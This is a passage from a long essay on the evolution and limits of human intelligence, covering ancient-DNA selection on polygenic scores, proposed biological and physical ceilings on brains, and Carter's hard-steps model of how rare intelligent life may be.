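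The same could be true of the variants in the intelligence score. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can hide or even reverse a variant's effect, so a weight measured in a rich industrial society may not apply elsewhere. A variant that helps someone sit through lessons might have made no difference to a herder's work, or made him worse at it. Most variants in a score are also just markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that have the effect. Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, points out that these links differ between populations, including past ones, so a score may be less meaningful in an ancient genome. *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, an announcement from the Broad Institute, which was involved in the research,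 states that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter.

The intelligence score could have risen through indirect selection if farming favoured leaner bodies. Over the same period, the score for body fat fell by 1.04 standard deviations, and the variants that reduce the risk factors for type 2 diabetes overlap heavily with those in the scores for intelligence, schooling and income. It is equally possible that selection for intelligence lowered the body fat score, and we cannot tell from the ancient genomes alone which trait selection acted on.

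Reich suggests a third trait, a tendency to plan or put off rewards. The schooling score is closely related to the age at which women have their first child, and he says its signal disappears once researchers adjust for that age. When Akbari and colleagues divided schooling into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, the scores for both showed selection, with no significant difference between them.

The score for brain volume showed no significant trend. This is only weak evidence against selection for intelligence, because brain volume and schooling have a genetic correlation of just 0.26. Selection that raised the schooling score by 0.63 should raise the brain volume score by about 0.16 at most, which a study with a standard error of about 0.12 could easily miss. The result also doesn't support the idea that genetic change shrank human brains after the ice age.

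Selection probably made the variants associated with schooling more common, given the East Asian result. The evidence that selection favoured intelligence itself is much weaker. In Infobae's *La evolución humana se aceleró en los últimos 10.000 años* (2026), the population geneticist Shamil Sunyaev makes the general point that it is very difficult to guess the biology behind a statistical signal.

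### Why the scores cannot rank living populations

None of this shows that one living population is genetically more intelligent than another. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* that polygenic scores become less accurate as people's ancestry differs more from that of the original study's participants. Average scores also differ between populations for reasons unrelated to the trait. Even real differences in the frequencies of variants need not add up to a difference in the trait, because a population may have more of some favourable variants and fewer of others.

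Gusev used a score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to demonstrate the problem. The score barely predicted who had the condition, yet it put some populations more than a standard deviation apart. When he used weights from family studies instead, four of the five populations switched sides of the world average. Rankings on a score for cognitive performance changed just as easily, sometimes after he altered a single technical setting. Akbari's test is less prone to these errors because it looks for change over time among people of similar ancestry.

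### Twentieth-century Iceland

The long rise in the schooling score may recently have reversed. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that Icelanders born later in the twentieth century had lower schooling scores than those born earlier. According to Reich, the average fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in a century. That is 0.03 per generation, about 16 times as fast as the ancient rise. If the decline continued at that rate, it would cancel the whole rise of 0.63 standard deviations in a little over 600 years.

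The average Icelander nevertheless spent far longer in school by the end of the century, because social changes had a much larger effect than genetic ones. Reich suggests that the genetic change happened because, where food is plentiful and few children die, people who start families early and have many children leave more descendants than people who wait and invest more in each child.

Gusev doubts that such studies measure selection at all. If the weights partly reflect wealth or region, and richer families have fewer children, a falling score may have nothing to do with variants that affect schooling. He cites a study of relatives that found no significant genetic link between schooling and number of children. In the same study, variants linked to better cognitive performance were also linked to having more children, though with considerable uncertainty.

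Selection can also differ between the sexes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that education affected reproductive success in opposite directions in men and women and cites similar findings from the Nordic countries. If the two effects were equally strong and the genes for schooling worked the same way in both sexes, the average score would hardly change.

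### Why people still differ

People have heritable differences in intelligence, which can persist even if selection has favoured intelligence for long periods. One reason is that mutation keeps producing harmful variants while selection removes them, so the best variants do not replace all the others.

Suppose that a harmful mutation arises in one in 100,000 copies of a gene per generation and that each copy reduces fitness by 1 per cent. The mutation's frequency, q, stops changing when selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them:

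0.01q = 0.00001

so q is 0.001. If 5,000 genes affect the brain in this way, the average person has ten such mutations. By chance some people have five and others fifteen, so people differ even though selection opposes every one of the mutations.

*What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* describes a study of very rare mutations in 14,133 people in Sweden, Estonia and Finland. Each disruptive or damaging mutation in a gene that normally varies little was associated with three months less schooling. The effect was more than twice as large for the subset of these genes that are especially active in the brain.

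Inbreeding provides separate evidence. Many harmful mutations do little damage unless a person inherits them from both parents, which is more likely if the parents are related. In 2015 Peter Joshi and colleagues studied 354,224 people and measured how much of each person's DNA was identical on both chromosomes of a pair. People with more identical DNA were shorter and did worse on cognitive tests. The researchers estimated that being the child of first cousins reduces height by 1.2 centimetres and education by ten months.

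Inbreeding lowers average intelligence, which suggests that recessive variants (those that have their full effect only in two copies) mostly lower it. If they were as likely to raise it, inbreeding would leave the average unchanged. One would expect this pattern if selection had long favoured higher intelligence and had removed the harmful variants that show their effects in a single copy. Families in which cousins marry may differ in other ways, but Joshi and colleagues found similar effects on different continents. However, the result does not show when the selection happened, and many of the mutations may also damage health in general.

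Mutation explains the rare variants better than the common ones that make up most of a polygenic score. Common variants persist partly because selection hardly affects each one. If an additional standard deviation of intelligence brought 0.2 per cent more children, a variant that raised intelligence by 0.01 standard deviations would bring 0.002 per cent more. In a population of 10,000, chance would affect that variant's frequency much more than selection would. Selection can still change average intelligence, as in the example with 1,000 variants, but a change in frequency from 50 to 50.8 per cent leaves almost all the variation in place.

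Genetic variation can also persist when a variant helps in one way and harms in another. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause serious disease. Researchers have not shown that such trade-offs maintain much of the variation in intelligence.

Changes in selection over time are better documented, at least for other traits. The frequency of a variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent. Akbari and colleagues also found that about a third of the variants they identified were roughly ten times older than constant selection would allow, so selection on them must have been weaker in the past or acted in the opposite direction. If the Icelandic decline is real, the variants in the schooling score have also been favoured at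 one time and opposed at another. Selection that keeps reversing may never eliminate either version of a gene.

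## Arguments for a ceiling near the human level

Humans forget names, make mistakes in simple arithmetic and can keep only a few things in mind at once. Some researchers take such failings as evidence of a ceiling, arguing that people would already be more intelligent if that were both possible and useful. But the limit might come from human history rather than from the nature of intelligence. Perhaps a more intelligent brain is possible but would not have helped people leave more offspring, or perhaps it would have helped but natural selection had no way to produce it.

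### What a better memory takes away

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why people have not already evolved the abilities that drugs such as Ritalin promise. Some improvements look easy, since geneticists have given mice better memories by making their brains produce more of one receptor. Yet Hills and Hertwig knew of no natural population with that change. They concluded that more memory or attention must eventually harm either the task it was meant to help or something else.

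Too much attention can harm its own task, because time spent on one thing is lost to another. Suppose a forager picks a fraction 1 − e^(−0.6t) of a bush's berries in t minutes and then walks for five minutes to the next bush. The number of bushes' worth she picks per minute is

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) ÷ (t + 5)

Her harvest rate peaks at 0.104 if she leaves each bush after 2.9 minutes. It is 0.075 if she leaves after one minute, and 0.067 if she stays for ten, when the bush is almost bare. A drug that made her stay for ten minutes would therefore reduce her harvest by more than a third from the peak. Some real drugs have similar effects. In one trial, the stimulant modafinil helped only people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine raised the scores of people who were poor at a word puzzle and lowered the scores of people who were good at it.

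As an example of how a gain in one mental ability can harm others, Hills and Hertwig cite Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit. He complained that he could not remember faces, because he noticed every change of expression. People with a large working memory more often miss their own name in a conversation they have been told to ignore, though they may just be better at ignoring it. According to a 2006 hypothesis, several inherited diseases became common among Ashkenazi Jews because the same genes raised intelligence. This is the least secure example, since that population was very small in the Middle Ages and the diseases could have become common by chance.

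These cases imply a ceiling only if every route to higher intelligence involves such a loss. The drug trials and Shereshevskii's memory show only that some routes do. People who are better at one mental ability tend to be better at others, which is some evidence that not every route does, although differences in general health could be hiding trade-offs. The history of hominins is better evidence. Their brains tripled in size and they became better at many things at once, and the drawbacks were mainly a greater need for food and more dangerous births, rather than losses in other mental abilities. Hills and Hertwig themselves claim only that a mind better in every respect is extremely unlikely, not that the mind cannot be improved.

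### Why evolution has not done it already

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a general test for drugs and genetic changes called the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a change would improve the human organism, why has evolution not already made it? They describe three kinds of good answer: conditions have changed, evolution could not make the change, or people want something other than fitness. If any of these applies to intelligence, its present level is not evidence of a ceiling.

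Conditions have changed since human brains evolved. Larger brains once meant a greater risk of starvation and of death in childbirth, but many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. A brain 10 per cent larger would need about 27 extra kilocalories a day, or a third of a slice of bread. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4. Ten per cent is roughly one standard deviation of brain size, so if the whole correlation were causal, the larger brain would add 6 IQ points. Later reviews put the correlation nearer 0.24, which would reduce the gain to less than 4 points. Concentrating on one thing for hours might also have exposed a hunter to predators, but an accountant can now do it safely.

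Evolution cannot make some things at all, such as silicon chips in the brain. It can also get stuck where every small change is harmful, even though a large one would help. For example, a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more easily, so selection may be unable to shrink the appendix away step by step, even if people would be better off without one. Nobody has identified an obstacle of this kind for intelligence, but the brain's dependence on slow signals is a plausible candidate.

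Selection may also not have had enough time to raise intelligence further. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation which raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 to 50 per cent of a population, or about 270,000 years, nearly the whole history of *Homo sapiens*. This figure is correct only if each copy of the mutation brings the advantage, although they call the mutation recessive. A recessive mutation would take far longer, because hardly anyone has two copies while it is rare. Lack of time is still a weak explanation for the present level of intelligence, since selection on many common variants at once can raise the average much faster.

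The harmful mutations that everyone carries are a better explanation, since people would probably be somewhat more intelligent without them. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of the force of selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against evolving parasites.

The third answer is that people value some traits that selection does not favour. The mice with improved memories were also more sensitive to pain, which would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild, but some people might accept more pain in exchange for a much better memory. A gene that made its carriers brilliant mathematicians but left them with slightly fewer children would disappear, however much everyone else benefited from their theorems, so its absence would not show that such minds are impossible.

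The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that the challenge assumes evolution produces optimal organisms. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating evolution only makes their test too cautious, so that it rejects some safe changes. This is a good defence of the challenge as a safety test but not as evidence for a ceiling, because each safe change it wrongly rejected would then count as a limit that does not exist.

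### Heat, delay, wiring and noise

Physics could set a ceiling that no change in diet or medicine would raise. In 1990 the anthropologist Dean Falk suggested that overheating had limited the size of the human brain until the blood became better at cooling it. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, calculated how quickly brain cells produce heat and how quickly blood carries it away. Thinner nerve fibres produce more heat for their volume because they have more surface for their volume, and the cell must keep pumping charged atoms across that surface. But fibres would have to be about ten times thinner than they are before the brain approached the 43 to 44 °C at which its cells suffer permanent damage. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014) also concludes that heat is not the main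 constraint on how large a brain can be.

Signal delay is a more serious problem. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, are slow. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. If a brain doubled in volume while keeping its shape, distances within it would grow by 26 per cent, so signals would have to travel 26 per cent faster to arrive as quickly as before. Since speed rises with the square root of width, each axon would have to be 59 per cent wider and, with its extra length, would take up about three times as much space. Fatty insulation makes long axons more efficient than this, but it also takes up space.

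Delay also limits how many cells can work closely together. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* shows that if signals must arrive within about a millisecond, a network in which nearly every cell can connect with every other can be no larger than about the size of a single column of cortex. Larger brains therefore consist of many small networks with relatively few long connections between them.

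The number of connections is itself a problem for larger brains. Linking each of U units to every other takes U(U − 1) connections, which is 90 for ten units and 9,900 for a hundred. Brains avoid most of these connections, but wiring still takes up a greater share of larger brains. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, puts that share at 9 per cent in pygmy marmosets and about 35 per cent in humans, and predicts about half in a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

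Hofman argues that processing capacity would peak at a brain size of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, or two to three times the present human size. He extended the trends found in living primates to brains larger than any primate has. As brains grow, the neocortex and its wiring take up a larger share, and the volume left for everything else peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres and falls to zero at about 8,750. Hofman assumes that processing capacity peaks at the same size as this remaining volume. Peter Cochrane and colleagues modelled signal speed and connections more directly. They concluded that the human brain is 20 to 30 per cent below the maximum processing capacity, which a brain of about twice the present volume would reach. Such a brain would have 25 to 43 per cent more processing capacity than ours, but nobody knows how much intelligence this would add.

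If brains cannot grow much, perhaps their cells could shrink. Nerve cells produce signals by opening protein gates called ion channels, which random heat motion can also open. A wide axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference, but in a very thin axon it can set off a false signal. *Axon size matters* describes a model in which false signals become exponentially more frequent as axons get thinner. Simon Laughlin, who helped to develop the model, told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 150 to 200 nanometres. Axons in the cortex average about 300 nanometres by Karbowski's figures, so they could shrink by no more than half, although the thinnest known axons measure only 100. Signals travel reliably above 500 nanometres, according to *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*. *The effect of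 cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* suggests that very small cells also have too little room for the mitochondria that would power their signals.

These limits are real, but the estimates of maximum brain size assume that the brain's design stays the same, and it has changed before. Larger rodent brains have larger nerve cells, so a rodent with as many nerve cells as a human (86 billion) would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Most primate nerve cells stay small in larger brains, and the human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms. Birds pack their nerve cells even more tightly than primates do. An estimate based only on rodents would have put the ceiling far below the human level.

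Even if human brains cannot get larger, average intelligence could still rise a long way, because some people with brains of ordinary size are far more intelligent than average.

### Miles's two ceilings

Miles, who claims that selection must stop at the human level, describes two ceilings. The first applies to animals without language. He argues that cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, so their groups must stay small to hold together. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while chimpanzee groups rarely exceed a hundred. Intelligence therefore settles at a modest level, above which groups would break down. In the human lineage, brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas, which can hold together thousands of unrelated people. Miles puts the odds of this at one in a billion species. He places the second ceiling immediately after this change, because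 he thinks culture now governs behaviour and leaves selection nothing to act on. He concludes that no species in the universe could have evolved to be smarter than humans, since any other intelligent species would have come by the same route.

The first proposed ceiling, cheating that destabilises groups, fits the evidence poorly. Primates with a larger neocortex tend to live in larger groups. Orangutans and octopuses live mostly alone, so they have no group for their intelligence to destabilise, yet neither has reached the human level. Cheating may limit intelligence in some species, but something else must limit it in these solitary animals.

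The second ceiling depends on the premise that culture ends natural selection, and genetic evidence contradicts this. Akbari's team found hundreds of genetic variants whose frequency selection had probably changed long after language began. Culture has even created new selection pressures. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy, as most people did before some began keeping dairy animals. Bostrom and colleagues report that for the past 5,000 to 10,000 years selection has favoured adults who can digest it, and that about 35 per cent of the world's adults now can.

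Variants associated with schooling also became more common, so it would not be enough for Miles to reply that digestion is not behaviour. Selection was acting on these variants, whatever they did for Bronze Age farmers. The genetic evidence does not show that intelligence is still rising, and in some modern populations selection may be lowering it. That would still contradict Miles, whose argument requires selection to have stopped. His prediction that aliens will have an average IQ of around 100 does not support his case, because testers set the average at 100 however well people reason.

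The forum post *sway's shortform* proposes a version that is easier to defend. A species clever enough for civilisation soon develops technology that removes the pressure to become cleverer, so the least intelligence that can start a civilisation is also roughly the most that evolution produces. This can be true even if selection never stops, provided that technology advances much faster than genes change. The descendants of Bronze Age farmers had computers within about 150 generations. But this difference in speed only explains why a species might be near the minimum when its civilisation begins, and doesn't limit what selection could do over the next million years.

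### Are humans near the minimum instead?

Bostrom draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and fill this role because they got there first. The blog Technically Exists (2018) notes, in support, that evolution took about 50 million years to get from the brains of rat-like animals to those of chimpanzees, but only about 5 million more to get to human ones, with only minor changes in structure. Such a gradual process was unlikely to reach its end just as civilisation began.

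The argument holds only if intelligence was rising until shortly before civilisation, and civilisation followed soon after intelligence crossed some threshold. The second condition looks doubtful. *Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 290,000 years before farming. People then took up farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The ancestors of New Guinea's farmers arrived there about 50,000 years ago. Unless widely separated populations all crossed the same threshold at nearly the same time, their common ancestors had already crossed it, and something other than intelligence caused the delay.

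That leaves at least 40,000 years, or about 1,400 generations, in which intelligence could have risen above the minimum. If it changed as slowly as hominin brain size did over the long run, it rose by only 0.14 standard deviations. If it rose as fast as the genetic score for intelligence has over the past 10,000 years, it rose by nearly 3 standard deviations. We therefore can't tell from the date of the first farms whether humans are very close to the minimum or well above it.

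Culture could explain the delay. Farmers need to know about seeds, storage, tools and seasons, and people may have needed thousands of generations to build up enough knowledge, however clever they were. Population size also affects how fast knowledge builds up. If one person in a million makes an important discovery in each generation, a connected population of a million makes one every generation on average, while a population of 10,000 makes one every hundred generations and may forget it before the next. The minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation could therefore be lower in a larger population. It also depends on the climate, on which plants and animals people can domesticate, and on having hands.

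A weaker form of Bostrom's conclusion still holds. The level of intelligence needed to start a civilisation has no obvious connection with the highest level a brain could reach, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able to start one were already close to that maximum.

### Which limits apply to what

Some of these limits apply to anything that thinks. No signal can travel faster than light, the number of links needed to connect every part to every other grows with the square of the number of parts, and time spent on one problem can't be spent on another. According to Scientific American, the trade-off between noise and energy affects computer chips as well as nerve cells. But brains are far from the most basic of these limits. Light is about three million times as fast as a signal in one of the body's fastest nerve fibres. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed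 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 15 watts and passes roughly 10^14 signals a second between its cells uses about 50 million times that amount for each signal.

Biological constraints such as slow axons, unreliable ion channels and a design that has to grow from an embryo might stop brains at two or three times their present size. In an essay for Edge, Bostrom wrote that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a constant, and that machines could in principle process information at least as efficiently as biological nervous systems.

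Scarce food, dangerous births, the risks of a long childhood and the need to watch for predators probably did the most to keep human intelligence near its present level. These constraints depended on how human ancestors lived, and for many people they have already weakened or disappeared. This makes higher intelligence less of a burden, but selection would produce it only if more intelligent people also had more children. In twentieth-century Iceland, people with higher genetic scores for schooling seem to have had fewer children.

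## What the timing of evolution says about how likely human-level intelligence was

Humans exist, so evolution can produce human-level intelligence, but we can't infer from our existence that it does so fairly often. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts the case of intelligence with that of sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so finding it in bats and dolphins is evidence that it is not.

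Shulman and Bostrom imagine two extreme cases, one in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence and another in which only one in 10^1000 does. In both cases, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. We can therefore learn little about the odds from our existence alone, and we need evidence that this selection effect does not guarantee, such as how late intelligence appeared and what else evolved alongside it.

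### Carter's argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long evolution would typically take to produce observers like us, if a planet stayed habitable forever, with how long the planet's star actually keeps it habitable. Mutation and selection determine the first time, and nuclear fusion determines the second, so there is no reason to expect them to be similar.

If evolution typically needed much less time than a planet's star allows, most observers would find themselves on a young planet, but we appeared when much of Earth's habitable time had gone. It would be a coincidence if the two times were about equal. If evolution typically needs far more time than the star allows, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them before their time runs out. Carter preferred this last possibility, which implies that observers like us are very rare. Critics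 have concentrated on his assumption that nothing else delayed evolution on Earth.

Carter attributed the improbability to a few hard steps, each a necessary event whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable life. If such a step happens at a constant rate of λ per billion years, the chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is about λt when λt is small. A step with an expected wait of 100 billion years therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of happening within 5 billion years.

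For two steps, the chance that both happen by time t would be λ₁t × λ₂t if their order didn't matter. If the second can only follow the first, half of those cases drop out. With n steps, only one of the n! possible orders will do, so the chance of finishing by time t is

P(t) = λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ ÷ n!

The chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as t to the power n. Doubling the time makes a single hard step twice as likely and a chain of five 32 times as likely.

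Now consider only the planets that complete the chain before the window closes at time T. The share of them that have finished by time t is

P(t) ÷ P(T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The λs have cancelled out, so successful planets have the same timing whether each step has an expected wait of 100 billion years or 10^100. To get the average finishing time, we add up the share of planets still unfinished at each moment:

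∫₀ᵀ [1 − (t/T)ⁿ] dt = T − T/(n + 1) = nT/(n + 1)

If n hard steps all finish within a window of length T, the average time left after the last one is T/(n + 1). A single step therefore finishes halfway through the window on average, and the last of five finishes five-sixths of the way through. Dividing the time used by the time left gives a rough estimate of n.

### How long Earth has left

Carter originally assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about 10 billion years. Roughly half of that has passed, which suggests one hard step. He allowed for one or two, and proposed the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as candidates.

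But the Sun is slowly getting brighter, and Earth will become too hot for complex life long before the hydrogen runs out. Most researchers have given land plants about another billion years, because they expect a warmer climate to make rainwater react faster with rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants starve. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue from recent data that this reaction depends less on temperature than assumed. Plants would then survive until the heat killed them, 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and got 1.35 to 1.87 billion years, depending on their assumptions. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly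 Shorten the Future Lifespan*, found that reactions on the sea floor could shorten the time, but that plants would probably still have more than a billion years.

The estimated number of hard steps is Earth's age, about 4.5 billion years, divided by the number of habitable years remaining. That gives four to five steps if 1.0 billion years remain, and two to three if 1.9 billion remain. Watson (2008) assumed that about a billion years remain and made four his best guess, while Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, raised his estimate to between four and eight.

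We can't estimate the number precisely from one planet. The next table gives (t/T)ⁿ for Earth, the share of successful planets that would finish at least as early as ours did.

| Number of hard steps | If 1.0 billion years remain | If 1.9 billion years remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 70% |
| 2 | 67% | 49% |
| 3 | 55% | 35% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 7 | 25% | 8% |
| 10 | 13% | 3% |
| 15 | 5% | 0.5% |

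A single hard step fits either figure comfortably, and ten fit the shorter one. Hundreds fit neither, because on planets where intelligence evolved despite needing that many, it would almost always appear just before the planet became uninhabitable. Shulman and Bostrom point out that luck therefore can't have sped up evolution at every stage, so ordinary selection must have been enough between a few hard steps.

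The remaining time is uncertain. Earth might become unsuitable for large animals before plants die out, and some other disaster might have cut that time short if humans had not evolved. A shorter remaining time would be consistent with more hard steps.

### Why hard steps look alike

Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, added that in histories where every step is completed in time, the hard steps take similar lengths of time however much they differ in difficulty. He illustrated this with someone who has an hour to open five combination locks by guessing, without remembering earlier guesses. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one of his examples where all five opened within the hour, they took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Someone who saw only these times could pick out the two easy locks, but couldn't tell which of the other three was the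 hundred-hour lock.

This happens because a hard step is about equally likely to occur at any moment in the window. The dates of n hard steps are therefore like n random points on a line. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the last piece is the time remaining. Overcoming Bias' *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the statistician David Aldous extended this result to branching histories, in which several processes compete to determine the next stage.

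The early appearance of life on Earth is poor evidence that life starts easily. If life had to begin before several other hard steps could follow, observers on any planet would probably find that life there had begun early.

### Putting odds on it

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a probability calculation in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). They used four transitions: the origins of life, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sex and human intelligence. They began by treating every order of magnitude for the expected wait as equally likely, so 1 to 10 million years was as likely as 1 to 10 trillion years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the transitions, correcting for the fact that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to record them.

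Before the update, there was an 18 per cent probability that waiting times were short enough to give a planet like Earth at least a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. The update reduced that probability to 0.03 per cent. It also left a probability of about 89 per cent that waiting times were so long that the chance was less than one in 10^24, roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

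If the transitions were possible all along, the dates rule out short waits, since some transitions took more than a billion years. But the dates can't distinguish a wait of 100 billion years from one of 10^15, because the λs cancel. The probability assigned to extremely long waits therefore comes from the range of waits that the researchers allowed at the start. If they had capped each of the four expected waits at about 4 billion years, half the probability would have gone to waits that give intelligence a better than 10 per cent chance of evolving.

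Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such caps unrealistically low. Their case is good for the origin of life, because a protein chain of 300 units could take more than 10^285 shapes and nobody knows how rare a combination of molecules the first living thing required. A range that includes trillions of years is much harder to justify for the change from apes to humans, because biologists know what the starting point was like, many of the ingredients of human intelligence occur in other animals, and hominin brains grew through a long series of intermediate sizes.

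### Delays that have nothing to do with luck

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps, though they don't claim to have refuted the model.

They argue in part that an event can look unique without being improbable, because other lineages may have done the same thing and died out. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with over 500,000 species of land plant. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

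The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from following, either by filling the niche or by destroying the conditions that allowed it to arise, which some biologists call "pulling up the ladder". For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun, so life could not start again in the same way even if it had started easily the first time.

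The other part of the case is that humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 per cent of its history, however easily they might have evolved. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and the level settled near today's only about 400 million years ago. People can't live permanently with less than 53 to 59 per cent of the present level, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent.

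Such delays reduce the number of hard steps that the timing suggests, because the wait for oxygen doesn't count as time spent waiting for luck. Suppose that 2.5 of the 4.5 billion years were unavoidable delay. The estimate is then two hard steps (2.0 ÷ 1.0) if a billion years remain, and about one if 1.9 billion remain. If we start the clock when oxygen reached modern levels, the estimate falls to 0.4 or 0.2, and the late arrival of humans is no longer a reason to believe in any hard step after the rise of oxygen. It doesn't exclude one either, since a single hard step would finish that early 29 or 17 per cent of the time.

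Carter had already answered an older version of this objection by pointing out that living things produce the oxygen, so its rise may itself have been a hard step, or the result of one. This is a good reply if the delay depended on an unlikely biological invention. But Mills and colleagues cite models in which, once photosynthesis exists, oxygen rises to modern levels without any further unlikely event. If those models are right, most of the wait was the time oxygen took to build up, though the invention of photosynthesis could still have been a hard step.

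Hanson replied to Mills in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that any one transition might have waited for suitable conditions. But he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for the transitions to be evenly spaced, and for the time left to be similar to the gaps between them, unless several were hard. He adds that we see no sign of other civilisations, so something must make visible ones extremely rare. If every step so far was easy, the obstacle must lie either in a planet's starting conditions or ahead of us.

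The even spacing of the candidate steps is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than it looks. The gaps between the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, and even the shortest is at least half a billion. If five events fell at random in a window of 5.5 billion years, all four gaps between them would be at least half a billion years only about one time in ten, so the steps are more evenly spaced than they would usually be under the model. A likely reason is that Hanson and Watson made even spacing one of the criteria for a hard step, which means the spacing of the chosen steps can't confirm the model's prediction.

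The similarity between the gaps and the time left is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. If it has 1.9 billion habitable years left, that is more than twice the average gap. Hanson himself wrote in *Fewer Harder Steps*, on Overcoming Bias, that a longer habitable future makes the simple model harder to accept.

### The five usual candidates

The table compares the two explanations, with dates in billions of years ago. The third column assumes five hard steps and a billion years remaining, and the fourth follows Mills and colleagues.

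| Step | Present by | Average date if all five were hard | Conditions first suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.5–3.9 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.4 | 2.7 | Unknown |
| Eukaryotes | 1.7 | 1.8 | By about 2.2 |
| Animals | 0.6 | 0.8 | Disputed, but after 2.4 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.0003 | 0.1 in the future | 0.4 |

Life appeared soon after Earth became habitable, but Hanson's result makes this weak evidence that life starts easily. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that life would have to have begun within about 5 million years of that point to show that its origin was not extremely rare. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* gives another reason why a hard step might come early. If a genetic code that was easier to evolve could have taken over the planet and then failed to support complex life, observers would exist only where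 one that could support it arrived first.

Photosynthesis that releases oxygen is a stronger candidate for a hard step, because nobody has a well-supported environmental explanation for when it evolved. The early oceans may have been too hot, at more than 70 °C, which is about the limit for the bacteria that do it, but in many climate models the oceans are much cooler.

Oxygen levels don't explain well when eukaryotes appeared. Eukaryotes needed at most 0.4 per cent of today's level, which the air probably had by 2.2 billion years ago, but their oldest fossils are half a billion years younger than that. Either eukaryotic cells were hard to evolve or something else delayed them. Some of those early fossils may come from separate lineages that evolved a similar kind of cell and died out, in which case this step happened more than once.

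Animals are the weakest of the five candidates because at least four other groups, including plants and fungi, separately evolved complex bodies made of many cells. Only animals combine such bodies with cells that can swallow other cells, but this may just be because the first animals kept other groups from evolving the same combination.

The transition from apes to humans matters most for the question of intelligence, and under the hard-steps model it probably included at most one hard step. If five hard steps fell at random in a window of 5.5 billion years, the chance that the last two fell within 6 million years of each other, the time since our split from chimpanzees, would be about 0.5 per cent. The chance that they fell within 70 million years of each other, roughly the time since the first primates, would be about 6 per cent.

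Whether there was even one hard step is a separate question. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) uses Carter's original two steps, with symbolic language as the second. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explain that language could have been hard to evolve because it might have needed a particular combination of gene variants that were useless separately, so selection could not have favoured them one at a time.

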